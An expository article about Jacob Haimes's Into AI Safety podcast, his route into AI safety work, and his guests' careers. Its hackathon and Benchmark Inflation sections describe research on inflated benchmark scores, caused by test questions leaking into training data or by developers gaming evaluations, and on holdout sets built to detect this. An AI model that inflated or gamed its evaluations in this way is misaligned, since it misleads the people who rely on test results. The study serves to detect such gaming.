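# Jacob Haimes's Into AI Safety podcast as a record of entering the field

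## The podcast, its host and its change of direction

*Into AI Safety* is a podcast about AI safety, the research, policy and organising work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. Jacob Haimes started it in October 2023, while living near Boulder, Colorado, and trying to move from a job in healthcare IT into the field. The early episodes document that attempt as it happened. Since March 2024 every new episode has been an interview, usually with someone who works in the field and occasionally with one of its critics. In late November 2026 the feed had 35 episodes. The newest was a conversation with Alex Obadia about AI agents that negotiate and coordinate with little human involvement.

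The recordings from the winter of 2023–24 document one person's attempt to get into AI safety, through proposals, team meetings and applications whose outcomes were not yet known. In later recordings, guests usually spend a chapter or so on how they entered the field and most of the conversation on the subject they work on.

### Haimes before AI safety

Haimes's CV lists a bachelor's in mechanical engineering (2017–2021), with a minor in computer science engineering, and a master's in computational modelling (2021–2022), both from the University of Colorado Boulder. The master's concentrated on optimisation methods, and work with a university lab led to two papers at a robotics conference. From May 2022 to January 2024, Haimes was information systems co-lead at Highlife Recovery, a clinic. The job was to introduce an electronic health record system, deal with the vendor, design the forms,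 automate prescriptions and help with the IT documents for the clinic's accreditation.

None of this was AI safety research, but it was a head start. Haimes had a technical master's degree, two publications and a stable job, which had gone from full-time to part-time by autumn 2023. Listeners who use the podcast as a guide to entering the field should take these advantages into account.

### The first purpose

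Before recording anything, Haimes explained the idea in *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Haimes argued that people thinking about entering AI safety are often told not to do a PhD first, but once they have learned enough to contribute, they find very few openings at their level. Apart from a salary, a PhD provides practice at research under someone who knows much more. Newcomers could in principle get that practice outside a university, but they would need mentors, and the field was growing too fast for its existing experts to mentor them all and still do their own work.

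Haimes's proposed remedy was to let each hour of mentoring help more people. One newcomer would record the feedback that peers and mentors gave, and other newcomers would listen. Haimes conceded that this would be worse than having one's own mentor, and offered only an intuition that much of the feedback one person gets would also be useful to others. In *Into AI Safety Podcast*, a page posted on a personal site the same month, Haimes (2023) called the show an "amplifier" of mentorship received and a "mentorship proxy" for other people making the same move.

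Field-building is work that brings people into a field and supports them there, through courses, fellowships, grants or offices. In the post, Haimes asked field-builders whether they considered the plan a blunder, and also raised the possibility that a podcast about being mentored could be a way for its host to get the best mentors. In response to that concern, Haimes promised to mentor others later and asked that nobody count the podcast in Haimes's favour when deciding whom to mentor.

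It is hard to tell how well the proxy worked. An early commenter on the post wrote that its names and resources had already been valuable. The show's audience looks small, or at least quiet. Its Apple Podcasts page had five ratings in mid-2026, all of them five stars.

### What the early feed contained

The podcast was meant to open with an episode about Haimes's path so far, followed by an "audio journal" of two projects. One was a research proposal for AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which teams work on proposed AI safety projects. The other was a study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Haimes had several meetings a week and planned to record them, with permission, and keep only the important parts.

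The feed turned out more mixed than that. Its first sixteen episodes, ending with the one that announced the change of direction, break down by the labels in their titles as follows.

| Label | Episodes | Length | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minisode | 9 | 9 to 31 minutes | Haimes alone, reflecting or giving advice |
| Feedback | 2 | 45 and 57 minutes | An experienced person goes through a proposal or application of Haimes's |
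| Hackathon | 2 | 49 and 69 minutes | Meetings of Haimes's team during a research sprint |
| Interview | 3 | 45 to 71 minutes | A guest talks about their path or their work |

The minisodes (Haimes's word for the short solo episodes) cover practical matters such as applying to programmes, keeping up with AI news, building a portfolio, reading a research paper and starting a podcast. One reports on a conference, and the longest goes through a survey paper on large language models.

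The feedback sessions come closest to the original idea. In the first, Remmelt Ellen, who helps run AI Safety Camp, discusses Haimes's proposal on how machine learning affects the risk of engineered pandemics. The note to the *FEEDBACK* episode links to the proposal as it stood at the time of recording. In his November 2023 post *Into AI Safety Episodes 1 & 2*, Haimes pointed listeners to this session as the best guide to where the show was heading.

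Only one more such session reached the main feed. In it, Esben Kran of Apart Research reviews an application to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, for career-transition funding. Apart Research runs open AI safety hackathons and a research fellowship, which its co-director, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, describes in a mentoring profile as global and remote-first. In a hackathon, or research sprint, teams carry out and submit a small research project in a short time, often a weekend. The two hackathon episodes come from Apart's November 2023 hackathon on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. The second episode contains the team's competing pitches and its first results.

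The audio journal was the smaller part of the show from the beginning. Four of the sixteen episodes record work in progress, or five counting an interview with Darryl Wright about a project he and Haimes were doing together. In more than half, Haimes talks alone.

### "Restructure Vol. 2" and after

On 11 March 2024 Haimes released a thirteen-minute minisode called "Restructure Vol. 2". In the spring 2024 notes to *Into AI Safety*, Haimes wrote that the main feed would from then on carry only material about AI in general, meant to be as accessible as possible. Recordings of work in progress, which Haimes calls research ride-alongs, would go to Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators by subscription. Advice and some thinking about personal goals prompted the change. Judging by the chapter marks, about two minutes of the episode cover advice from someone named Pete, and about six cover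 what Haimes wanted from the show.

In the audio, Haimes also announces a plan to remove published episodes from the feed. Haimes then dropped the plan and added a correction at the top of the written note. The reversal matters to anyone using the show as a record, because the early episodes are the only ones on the main feed that document the job search from the inside.

That record is short, though. The last ride-along material on the main feed dates from February 2024, the month Haimes started working at Apart Research. Public listeners can follow his search for a way into the field, but they get no comparable recordings of his first months in the job.

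The intended audience changed too. The 2023 posts were written for people who want a career in AI safety. By spring 2024 the show was described as helping "everyone, regardless of background" take part in conversations about the rules that should govern AI, and the description on its current site still has that wording. Advice for someone who wants to become a researcher may be of little use to someone who wants to join a public debate.

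Three more interview episodes followed that spring. The last, with Igor Krawczuk, came out on 3 June 2024 and ran just under three hours. No episodes came out for the next fifty weeks. The podcast resumed on 19 May 2025 with Tristan Williams and Felix de Simone, who had been part of an AI Safety Camp team that studied whether constituents do any good by contacting their legislators about AI.

Haimes very probably kept podcasting during the break. Krawczuk, the last guest before it, became his co-host on a second show, muckrAIkers, which has an episode reviewing NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference held that December. Haimes says in *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal* that the two try to separate "muck from meaning" in press releases, news coverage and academic papers about AI.

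Both belong to Kairos.fm, a podcast network that Haimes founded to spread accessible technical material. His CV dates the founding to October 2023. In spring 2024, the description of *Into AI Safety* still directed listeners to a separate website and did not mention Kairos.fm, so the CV date is probably when the first show started, before the network had its name. Another Kairos.fm show, on universal basic income, followed in June 2026, hosted by Joe Williams, a freelance translator who lost a livelihood to AI in 2025.

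Episodes of *Into AI Safety* have been longer and less frequent since the podcast returned from its break. Haimes released the first sixteen in seventeen weeks, while the sixteen since the break took about a year and a half and typically run well over an hour. Supporters of the Kairos.fm Patreon can hear extended versions of some of these episodes. The extended interview with the cybersecurity founder Zainab Majid has more than thirty minutes of extra material.

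Haimes still covers the podcast's original subject, getting into AI safety, by asking guests how they did it. In the April 2026 interview with Su Cizem, a policy analyst, he first asks for one sentence on the state of AI governance and then asks how Cizem came to work in the field. According to the chapter lists in Haimes's 2026 notes to *Into AI Safety*, six of the eight episodes released between October 2025 and June 2026 have a chapter on the guest's background or route into the field. Two of the guests since the 2024–25 break help run programmes that help people enter the field. Li-Lian Ang works at BlueDot Impact, which teaches online AI safety courses in small groups with a facilitator. Ryan Kidd co-leads MATS, a selective programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, mainly in Berkeley and London.

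### Recordings, notes and dates

Haimes and Kran went through the funding application before Haimes had sent it, so they did not know that it would fail. Haimes linked to a copy from the time of the recording, so listeners can read the application and compare the advice with the result. Someone writing a memoir about getting into AI safety, by contrast, would already have got in and would know which contact or course had mattered. They would be tempted to shorten the rest, or to treat a rejection as a useful detour.

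Hindsight also enters the record because Haimes chose which recordings to release, often long after they were made. The recordings of the November hackathon came out in January and February 2024, and in the episode list of *Into AI Safety*, Haimes mentions in the first note that the team had won first place. Haimes might have released a losing team's meetings too, given that the unsuccessful funding application was published. But the written notes date from the time of release and often reveal outcomes that nobody on the recordings knew yet.

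The speakers also knew they were being recorded. A mentor may be gentler about a weak proposal when strangers will be listening, and Haimes planned from the start to edit the sessions down. The recordings are better evidence of the advice people gave than of everything they thought.

The main feed dates some early episodes later than their first release. Haimes put the introductory episode on the show's own website around 22 October 2023 as episode 0, but on the feed it is episode 1, dated 13 November. The session with Ellen was out by 9 November, but its feed date is 27 November. According to the note to the 11 December episode, the show was returning from a month-long hiatus, yet the feed has an episode from just one week before. Haimes had evidently released the first three episodes on the website and then added them to the other platforms during the break.

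Because of the delay between recording and release, an interview can describe something that has since changed. Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT and co-founder of the non-profit StakeOut.AI, appeared in three instalments in March 2024. The conversation covers the non-profit's work, copyright, open-source models and deception by AI systems, among other topics. When the first part came out, Haimes told readers in *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park* that the organisation had dissolved in late February because no funder would support it. Especially for the early episodes, a feed date shows only the latest a conversation could have taken place, so listeners have to work out the order of events from the notes and from what the speakers say.

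## How Haimes got in, step by step

Before he started the podcast, Haimes asked people what had helped them most in getting into AI safety. They usually said that courses help somewhat, but contributing to research helps much more. They gave him lists of Discord servers, job boards, research groups and grants. Most of the jobs he found were for experienced people, with five years in a relevant field or preferably a PhD. Many of the positions open to beginners required a move to Washington, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Haimes wrote on LessWrong that he messaged people, applied for everything open to him and "found no traction".

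He then tried to make his own opportunities. Through people in his BlueDot Impact course on AI governance, he met a researcher willing to work with him on interpretability. He also saw a post by Linda Linsefors about leading a project at AI Safety Camp, doubted that he qualified, and wrote to ask. She thought he could be a good fit. When a commenter with a full-time job asked for advice, Haimes recommended taking a BlueDot course with a group, because the connections can turn into projects.

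Haimes therefore had two projects under way when he began recording. The notes to the early episodes are mostly chapter marks and reading lists, so they are a better guide to the topics of the advice than to its wording.

### Proposing a project

Haimes's ambitious AI Safety Camp proposal was titled *The Effect of Machine Learning on Bio-Engineered Pandemic Risk*. He wanted to estimate how the likelihood of an engineered pandemic causing mass suffering and death would change with the capability and accessibility of machine-learning systems. His first motivation was to establish a "cutoff point", presumably a level of capability at which restrictions should begin. The proposal's keywords included forecasting and criminology.

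In the review session, Haimes and Remmelt Ellen drew on three papers listed in the Into AI Safety notes. One describes a system for designing drug molecules, and another discusses how people could misuse such systems. The last separates the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. That distinction matters for a proposal about "machine learning" in general, because a chatbot might help an untrained person find and follow existing instructions, while a design tool might help a specialist make something more dangerous than anything that already exists. An estimate that combined the two risks would be hard to use in policy.

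Haimes submitted the proposal, but it probably never became a camp project. His CV has no entry for AI Safety Camp, and the notes to later episodes do not mention the proposal again. He wrote that he had learned a lot just from taking it through several drafts.

### Meeting people

In autumn 2023 Haimes went to EA Global in Boston, a conference for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He recorded a ten-minute minisode about his takeaways. In the notes, Haimes mentions only his plans for the podcast: a stock of finished episodes, a new one every two weeks from early December, more platforms and an anonymous feedback form.

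The names in the later episodes and papers are a better guide to which contacts mattered. Alice Rigg was on Haimes's hackathon team in November and a guest on the show in December. Cenny Wenner, another teammate, later shared first authorship of a paper with him. Esben Kran, a former CEO of Apart Research, helped organise the hackathon, reviewed Haimes's funding application and co-authored the same paper. Nothing in the notes connects any of them with the Boston conference. Haimes worked with all three on something specific, which fits the advice he had heard about projects.

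### Applying to programmes

Into AI Safety's December *MINISODE* on applications lists programmes that a newcomer could apply to in winter 2024, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact, the Astra Fellowship (which placed people with experienced advisers) and ARENA (an intensive course in the programming skills used in alignment research). It also lists resources that need no application, such as fast.ai's free deep-learning course, the data-science competition site Kaggle and Apart's hackathons.

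A week later Haimes released a 71-minute conversation with Rigg, a mechanistic interpretability researcher from Ottawa. According to *Applications w/ Alice Rigg*, the two compared their experiences of applying to such programmes. Rigg had also written a research plan for AI Safety Camp, on "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, and Haimes linked to it in the notes, so listeners could compare it with his own proposal. He invited them to join the weekly reading group Rigg led on a public Discord server.

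Haimes had planned to apply to MATS. His CV does not list MATS, Astra or ARENA, so he evidently did not enter the field through a selective training programme. It is unclear how many of these programmes he applied to, so it is hard to say whether his approach to applications was bad or the odds were poor.

### Showing ability

Four minisodes from January and February 2024 are about becoming, and looking like, someone worth working with.

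- The episode on portfolios discusses what to include, why the visual side matters and how to write an "About" page. It links to free tools, including GitHub Pages, which Haimes uses for his own site.
- The one on reading papers begins with the parts of a typical paper and goes on to the order in which to read them, how much to skip and how to take notes.
- For keeping up with AI, Haimes recommends a feed reader, a filter for new papers, a reference manager and a YouTube channel. He warns that he is always changing his methods.
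- The episode on starting a podcast reviews his own path. Haimes links to recording tools such as OBS, Craig and Riverside.

Haimes gave this advice while he was still looking for work in the field or had only just found it. The portfolio episode came out on 29 January, days before his first AI safety jobs began, and the episode on reading papers came out on 12 February. No source records whether an employer looked at his portfolio. The podcast became part of that portfolio, and on his CV Haimes quotes Igor Krawczuk calling the podcast "one of the better AI safety intro media".

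### The project with Darryl Wright

Haimes's research with Darryl Wright was about polysemanticity, in which one artificial neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in an image model might respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This makes the network harder to interpret, because the neuron's activity does not show which of the two the network has detected.

Haimes and Wright were investigating whether they could discourage polysemanticity during training. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number that measures its errors, and researchers can add a penalty to that number to discourage a property they do not want. The penalty may make the network easier to understand but worse at its task, so it makes sense to start with a small experiment. They used a "toy model", a network small enough to study closely, and a decoder task that Haimes illustrated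 with a diagram in the notes.

In the January interview, Wright also talks about classifying supernovae, and the conversation ends with hurdles and lessons learned. Wright is probably the collaborator Haimes met through the governance course, though the LessWrong post does not name him. The project is not on Haimes's CV, and it seems to have led to less than the work he began over one weekend in November.

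### The hackathon

Apart's evaluations hackathon took place in late November 2023. Haimes's teammates were Rigg, Wenner and Lucie Philippon, who was at the French organisation EffiSciences. The others all gave their affiliation as "independent".

In the second recording, the team considers two ideas. According to the chapter marks in Into AI Safety's *HACKATHON*, the pitch on extending "locked models" lasts about eighteen minutes and the one on "retroactive holdout datasets" about eleven. The team chose the holdout datasets.

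The idea addresses a weakness of public benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. When the questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data. Developers may also keep whichever version of a model scores best. Either way, the score can rise without the model getting better at what the test is supposed to measure. The usual protection is a holdout set, a random part of the questions that the test's creators keep private. Most benchmarks do not have one, so the team tried to make one for a benchmark that had already been published.

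Suppose, for example, that a public test has 100 questions, and researchers write 100 more in the same style and keep them private. A model that predates the public test gets 36 right on the old questions and 35 on the new ones, which suggests the two sets are equally hard. A newer model gets 90 on the old set and 78 on the new one. If the sets are equivalent, the extra 12 points must come from the public test's influence on how developers built the newer model.

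The team used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. In one example from the team's report, about what happens if you eat turkey meat, the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the popular but false one is that you become drowsy. For *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues (2023) made two new sets of questions for the benchmark's misconceptions category. They wrote 24 questions by hand, mostly from Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. They also had GPT-4 generate 99, then dropped 27 at random so that an older model, davinci-002, would score the same as on the original.

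| Model | Original TruthfulQA questions | Hand-written set | GPT-4-generated set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci-002 | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93% | 75% | 93% |

The team concluded that GPT-4 did not appear to have gamed TruthfulQA, but called that conclusion weak. The newer GPT-4 did 18 points worse on the hand-written questions, but with only 24 questions, that is a difference of about four answers. GPT-3.5 did 24 points better on the generated set than on the original, so matching the two sets' difficulty for one old model had not made them equally hard for newer ones. The team had also used GPT-4 to write the generated set, which was an odd choice for testing whether GPT-4 had gamed the benchmark.

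The project won the hackathon. The result was impressive for a weekend's work, mainly because of its method, and the team published its code and data so that others could check the result.

### From a weekend project to a paper

The follow-up took most of a year and reversed the finding on GPT-4. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner et al., 2024) evaluated twenty models and found scores inflated by as much as 16 percentage points. The inflation was 11.1 points for GPT-4, 13.1 for GPT-3.5 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The seven authors, who included Kran but not Rigg or Philippon, all gave Apart Research as their affiliation.

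This time people wrote all the new questions, without any help from language models. They drew a question at random from the original, then wrote a new one on a similar topic with a similar structure. The resulting set, Retro-Misconceptions, had to pass four tests before the team would use it:

- **Difficulty.** Three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to do about equally well on both sets. The differences were between 1 and 3 points, within the margin of error.
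- **Machine classification.** The team trained BERT, an older language model, to tell which set a question came from. It was right 53.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.
- **Similarity of meaning.** Software turned each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The team then checked whether questions within each set resembled one another about as much as they would if someone had mixed the two sets and divided them at random.
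- **Human judgement.** Twenty-three people looked at groups of three questions and tried to pick the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly below the one in three expected from guessing.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of these tests, but that does not show that the sets are the same. For davinci-002, the margin of error on difficulty was 8 points, so the test could have missed a real difference of several points. The similarity test passed narrowly, with a p-value of 6.7%, where anything below 5% would have been a failure. The largest gaps are therefore fairly convincing, but a gap of a few points could come from the questions themselves.

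An earlier study that Haimes and colleagues cite gives the finding some independent support. Researchers hid one wrong answer from TruthfulQA questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the exact wording 12% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the test was in its training data.

The paper goes further and concludes that developers will game evaluations if nobody oversees them. But a gap in scores can't establish that anyone did so deliberately, because it looks the same when test questions get into the training data by accident. Haimes and colleagues had distinguished this implicit gaming from the deliberate kind in the hackathon report.

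The result also covers only one category of one benchmark, and leaves out its "adversarial" questions. TruthfulQA selected those by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Retro-Misconceptions is reliable only for models with training data from before January 2024, when parts of it went online. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about current models, although the method could work again with new questions.

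### Asking for money

Kran's review of Haimes's application to Open Philanthropy lasted 45 minutes. Judging by Haimes's published chapter marks, they spent about five minutes on the proposal, three on the personal statement, seven on the budget, and ten on questions about funding. The budget and funding questions together took more than three times as long as the proposal, which newcomers might not expect.

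The reading list includes Open Philanthropy's guide to "reasoning transparency", its term for making clear how a writer reached a conclusion and how confident they are in it. The list also includes a description of the kinds of people wanted in AI governance and names two other possible funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund.

When Haimes released the episode in February 2024, he gave no reason for the rejection but still thought the recording could help him and others with future applications. Listeners can't learn from it which parts of the application to change, since the rejection may have been due to the plan, the applicant's background or the competition that round.

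### Getting work

Haimes's job at the clinic ended in January 2024, and his CV lists three new roles starting in February. At Apart he became a research project manager, looking after remote teams and developing the fellowship's curriculum. In 2024, workshops accepted six papers from the projects he managed.

At BlueDot Impact, Haimes led weekly discussion groups for the AI Safety Fundamentals course and worked with more than 45 people. He had done the readings for that course by himself, after taking the governance course with a cohort.

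The third role was at the Odyssean Institute, which promotes a decision-making method called the Odyssean Process. Haimes, whose own grant application had just failed, led grant writing there for work applying the method to advanced AI. He also compiled more than 90 open questions about AI and wrote a blog post on the word "emergence" that received over 6,000 views. The CV does not list the hours or pay for any of the three roles, so it is unclear whether any one of them would have replaced his previous income.

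No source says that winning the hackathon got Haimes his job at Apart, though the two may be connected. He won Apart's event in November, one of its organisers reviewed his funding application, and he started there in February. Haimes has also said that Apart helped him start his career and that he would not be where he is without it, but he could have meant the hackathon, the feedback, the job or all of these. The organisers of another Apart hackathon, where Haimes gave a talk, described him as an Apart fellow, so he may have joined through the fellowship and become a manager later.

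### How unusual this was

Few people who enter an Apart hackathon get as far as Haimes did. In November 2025, Apart Research counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, along with 485 research reports, 105 fellows and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. That is about one fellow for every 48 participants and one placement for every 167.

These ratios are only a rough guide to anyone's chances. The total may include more than 1,000 people who were in a hackathon that same weekend and hadn't had time to go further. Apart also says it has limited data on people who attend at local sites, some of whom have since changed careers. But it seeks out experienced scientists and engineers, and some of those it placed might have found work in AI safety anyway. The odds are presumably much better for a winning team, like Haimes's, than for the average participant.

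Apart's path is deliberately selective. A hackathon takes about 48 hours, and the best teams can then join the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning an idea into a research proposal. In the fellowship that follows, participants have four to six months to produce a paper. Haimes entered before Apart introduced the Studio in late 2024. A year after its introduction, Apart had admitted 45 hackathon participants to the Studio.

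Money limits the later stages more than the first. Apart said a hackathon for at least 300 people cost about $12,500, or roughly $40 each, compared with $1,000 for each person in the Studio and $5,000 for each fellow. It had about four full-time staff and said it could not support all its qualified applicants. It was asking donors for about $90,000 to hire another research project manager, the job Haimes has.

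Apart has continued to run programmes in 2026, some on narrower subjects. In May it was taking applications for a part-time fellowship with Atlas Computing, in which small teams work with mentors on ways to specify what software should do and check that it does so. *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* gives 31 May as the deadline.

Local groups also host Apart's hackathons in person. In Bogotá, unpaid organisers ran a site for its Global South hackathon with about $3,030 from Apart and $400 from AI Safety Colombia. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* puts the cost at $104 per participant and $310 per finished report, excluding the prizes, judging and platform that Apart paid for centrally. The organisers followed up with one-to-one conversations and daily posts about entry-level opportunities. They were still waiting to hear which participants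 Apart would select for its research programmes.

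## How the guests got in

Haimes got into AI safety with a technical master's degree and a research project that began at a weekend hackathon. Most of the people he has interviewed since March 2024 brought more than that, often a career in another field. When he asks how they got in, they tend to describe several moves over a few years, and the early ones were often unrelated to AI.

### A security career and a recommendation

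Haimes released his interview with Zainab Majid on 12 May 2026. He had played a part in her career, so listeners hear about it from both of them.

Majid studied physics and specialised in computational astrophysics, where she liked statistics and looking for anomalies. After her master's she moved into digital forensics and incident response, the branch of cybersecurity that investigates how hackers got in, what they took and whether they still have access. She did this for most of a decade at Stroz Friedberg. Most of her cases are confidential, but she can say that she worked with Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

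Much of the work was reading logs, the records computers keep of sign-ins, installed programs and so on. She describes having a hundred Excel files open at once. After ChatGPT came out, she began to think that language models could do some of this reading. She took a BlueDot Impact course to get an overview of AI safety and security, where she met Haimes.

When she was considering a move into research, Haimes told her that her security background was a strength, and she still remembers the conversation. She had been in danger of explaining the background away because it wasn't typical in the field.

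Haimes then asked Majid to join a team of mainly engineers that needed a security specialist. The team was studying CyberSecEval, Meta's test of whether language models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. She says some of the test's problems were in its code and others in its assumptions about security. It relied too much on certain security-testing tools and too little on how attacks happen in practice. (A tool that scans code for risky patterns might, for example, flag a weak random-number generator in a program that only uses it to shuffle songs.) The team's paper, *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, and Haimes links to it in the notes to the episode *Building Asymmetric Defense w/ Zainab Majid*.

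Majid also worked on a second research project and went to networking events in London. She believed that if she put herself in the right places often enough, one day it would be the right time. She met a founder with an AI background who was in Entrepreneur First, a startup accelerator, and wanted a security specialist as a co-founder. The person running their group at the accelerator became the third co-founder. Their company, Asymmetric Security, raised 4.2 million, presumably dollars, in its first funding round.

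During the recording, Haimes asked Majid who had suggested her to the founder. She named an intermediary, apparently Esben Kran (the automatic transcript has "Espin" and "Aspen"), who had once reviewed Haimes's funding application. Haimes then asked who had suggested her to the intermediary. She had not known, but she guessed that it was Haimes, and he said yes.

Her expertise probably helped her most. Haimes and the founder both wanted her on the project because of it, and it also shaped the product. In an early experiment, she gave a synthetic log file to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and asked it to find anything bad. Claude found one very obvious thing. She got much better results by dividing the work into the steps she had used to train junior analysts, which would have been hard for someone who had never trained any.

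On its own, the course gave her only an overview and an introduction to Haimes, whose advice may have kept her from starting again as a junior researcher. He then saw her work on the CyberSecEval project, which gave him a good reason to recommend her. She also learned from the project how few security specialists were involved in AI safety at the time.

The recommendation got Majid considered. According to Haimes, the founder was also looking at other candidates and found her far better than any of them. His account is second-hand and reflects well on him, but it fits the rest. A recommendation for someone with less experience might have led to no more than a pleasant conversation.

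The newcomers Haimes had in mind in 2023 would find Majid's route hard to copy. He had complained that most jobs in the field asked for about five years of relevant experience, and she had more than that.

It is also debatable how much of Asymmetric's work is AI safety. When Haimes interviewed Majid, the company's software could do an initial review of a hacked email account in minutes, which would take a junior analyst a couple of days. She said it was 98% accurate in the company's own tests on email cases, the simplest kind. Most such hacks are ordinary fraud. The connection with AI safety is that Majid expects AI to make software flaws easier to exploit. She expects sudden surges of attacks, which defenders could handle only by working much faster.

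### From philosophy to policy

Su Cizem, another guest Haimes met through BlueDot, entered AI safety without an earlier profession. In the episode *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, Cizem describes changing direction three times.

Cizem studied philosophy and was thinking about a PhD, probably in philosophy of mind. Then a required applied ethics class introduced Peter Singer's argument that people who can help others may have a duty to do so, and Cizem found it hard to justify six more years of philosophy. Cizem took a year off and worked for a Dutch startup that donated its profits, where a boss arranged a place on an introductory course in effective altruism. Cizem learned about AI safety through the course, about a month before ChatGPT came out.

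The second change was to AI safety. Cizem read whatever was available but got stuck on the technical material, so used savings to pay for a one-year master's in AI and ethics at Northeastern University London. The degree included coding and machine learning. A student visa limited paid work, but BlueDot's remote course took only a couple of hours a week. Many people at the university were sceptical about AI safety, so Cizem ran a weekly introduction for classmates. Cizem also wrote to Haimes, and the two held a webinar for professionals without a technical background.

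Cizem's move to policy was partly luck. A university project on how the US, China and middle powers govern cybersecurity needed someone who knew about AI, and Cizem got the job despite having no training in international relations. Cizem then became AI adviser at a "track two" meeting, where former officials and others close to governments talk unofficially. Participants from the US, the EU, India and China considered a scenario in which a non-state group used AI models from several countries in a biological attack. They all accepted that the danger was real but said their countries' existing policies would not allow the response it needed.

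Cizem left "horrified", thinking that even if the models were safe, international politics might not cope with them. Cizem then worked with a French AI safety organisation around the Paris AI summit, and is now an analyst at The Future Society, which works on AI governance.

The master's was an expensive way to learn some machine learning, but it proved unexpectedly useful on the international relations project. Cizem would have been a beginner among computer scientists, but was the one who understood AI on that team. Similarly, Majid was the security specialist on a team of engineers. Both got their chance by joining people who lacked their knowledge, which may be a better strategy for a newcomer than competing with specialists in the same subject.

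Cizem doesn't present any of this as a career plan. Cizem says funding "comes and goes" and thinks only a few months ahead. Cizem also suggests that people choosing a policy job consider what they bring as individuals, including their citizenship, and which political views they couldn't work alongside. Haimes replies that this jumping around is closer to most people's experience than the linear path they imagine.

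### Volunteers and a camp project

Will Petillo had been a teacher, a paralegal, a semiconductor engineer and a video game programmer. In Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* (2025), he says he had read about AI risk on LessWrong 10 or 15 years earlier without being entirely convinced. ChatGPT made the subject feel more urgent at a time when he was tired of making games.

He tried technical work first. He began building an editor, using his experience with games, in which anyone could make small test worlds and check how safely different algorithms behaved in them. He showed it at an online unconference, helped with another participant's research and interviewed several more on video. These volunteers impressed him more than the big AI companies did. But he came to think good technical ideas would make no difference if policy and money favoured worse ones. By then he also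 found it hard to concentrate on code and preferred working with people.

Petillo had meanwhile joined PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns to slow the development of the most advanced AI models. He joined partly to argue, because he feared its protests would backfire. Joining took one click on a link to its Discord server. Anyone could attend the weekly meetings, where members reported what they had done and asked for help. He now leads the team that welcomes new members and finds them something to do.

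Petillo's way in was about as easy as one can be, though that depends on what counts as being in the field. He went through no selection process and has real responsibility, but he volunteers close to full time, which only people with savings or some other income can do.

Tristan Williams and Felix de Simone came on the show to discuss their AI Safety Camp project on contacting legislators. According to the episode, *Making Your Voice Heard w/ Tristan Williams & Felix de Simone*, they concluded that it is useful for more people to share their views with their representatives, and they built an online tool to help. They also reviewed existing studies, and the reading list includes surveys of congressional staff and a field experiment on whether constituents' calls affect legislators' votes. In their write-up, *Talking to Congress*, they advise people to learn what their own legislator works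 on and to combine a specific request with a personal story.

The project needed no machine-learning research, and the question mattered to organisations that were deciding how to spend their time in Washington. It may also have led de Simone into lobbying. Petillo mentions a PauseAI lobbyist called Felix, presumably de Simone, who asked policymakers what it would take for them to lead on AI. One said ten letters from constituents within a week. This is a campaigner's anecdote, and the policymaker made no firm promise, but a small local group could produce ten letters.

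### Starting something new

Some guests started an organisation instead of joining one. Andres Sepulveda Morales had been a web publisher at his university and then a software developer at a company serving drinks distributors. He lost his job to layoffs three times between 2023 and 2025. In *Beyond the Hype*, an interview about his work, he explains that he realised he cared more about whom he helped than about what he did. He founded Red Mage Creative, a consultancy that helps small organisations use AI. It charges non-profits lower rates and offers training in English and Spanish.

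Sepulveda Morales also leads the Fort Collins chapter of Colorado's Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group. Judging by the chapter marks in Into AI Safety's *Layoffs to Leadership w/ Andres Sepulveda Morales*, he and Haimes spend about twenty minutes on tech layoffs and about the last fifteen on how listeners can build a tech community where they live. That advice is useful in places that have no AI safety employers. Much of his work is closer to teaching people about AI than to preventing serious harm from it, though the conversation also covers manipulative design in AI products and Colorado's AI law.

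Evan Miyazono came from physics. After a doctorate at Caltech, he went from quantum networking to Protocol Labs, a blockchain company, and then founded the non-profit Atlas Computing. In *Design for Provably Safe AI with Evan Miyazono*, Garfield describes Atlas as committed to "provable safety", which means writing a formal specification for an AI system's output and constraining the system to meet it.

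Miyazono explains in *Mapping Civilization's Resilience Gaps w/ Dr. Evan Miyazono*, an Into AI Safety episode from later in 2026, why Atlas moved away from that research towards what he calls "field strategy". Its staff look for important problems that no organisation clearly owns, work out what would help and find the people best placed to do it. Atlas was still running its fellowship on software specifications with Apart that year, however. Miyazono now helps decide which projects get started, and so what openings other people will have. He and Haimes spend about 17 minutes on skill and "value alignment" and 23 on how to avoid capture by funders.

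Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow with Max Tegmark at MIT, founded StakeOut.AI with Harry Luk and a third person, whose name Haimes removed because of the requirements of her new position. The organization campaigned for AI regulation and tried to involve the general public, but it did not last. The Into AI Safety episode *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)* has chapters on a scorecard of proposals for governing AI, a webinar for Hollywood, and comments to US regulators, including one to the Copyright Office.

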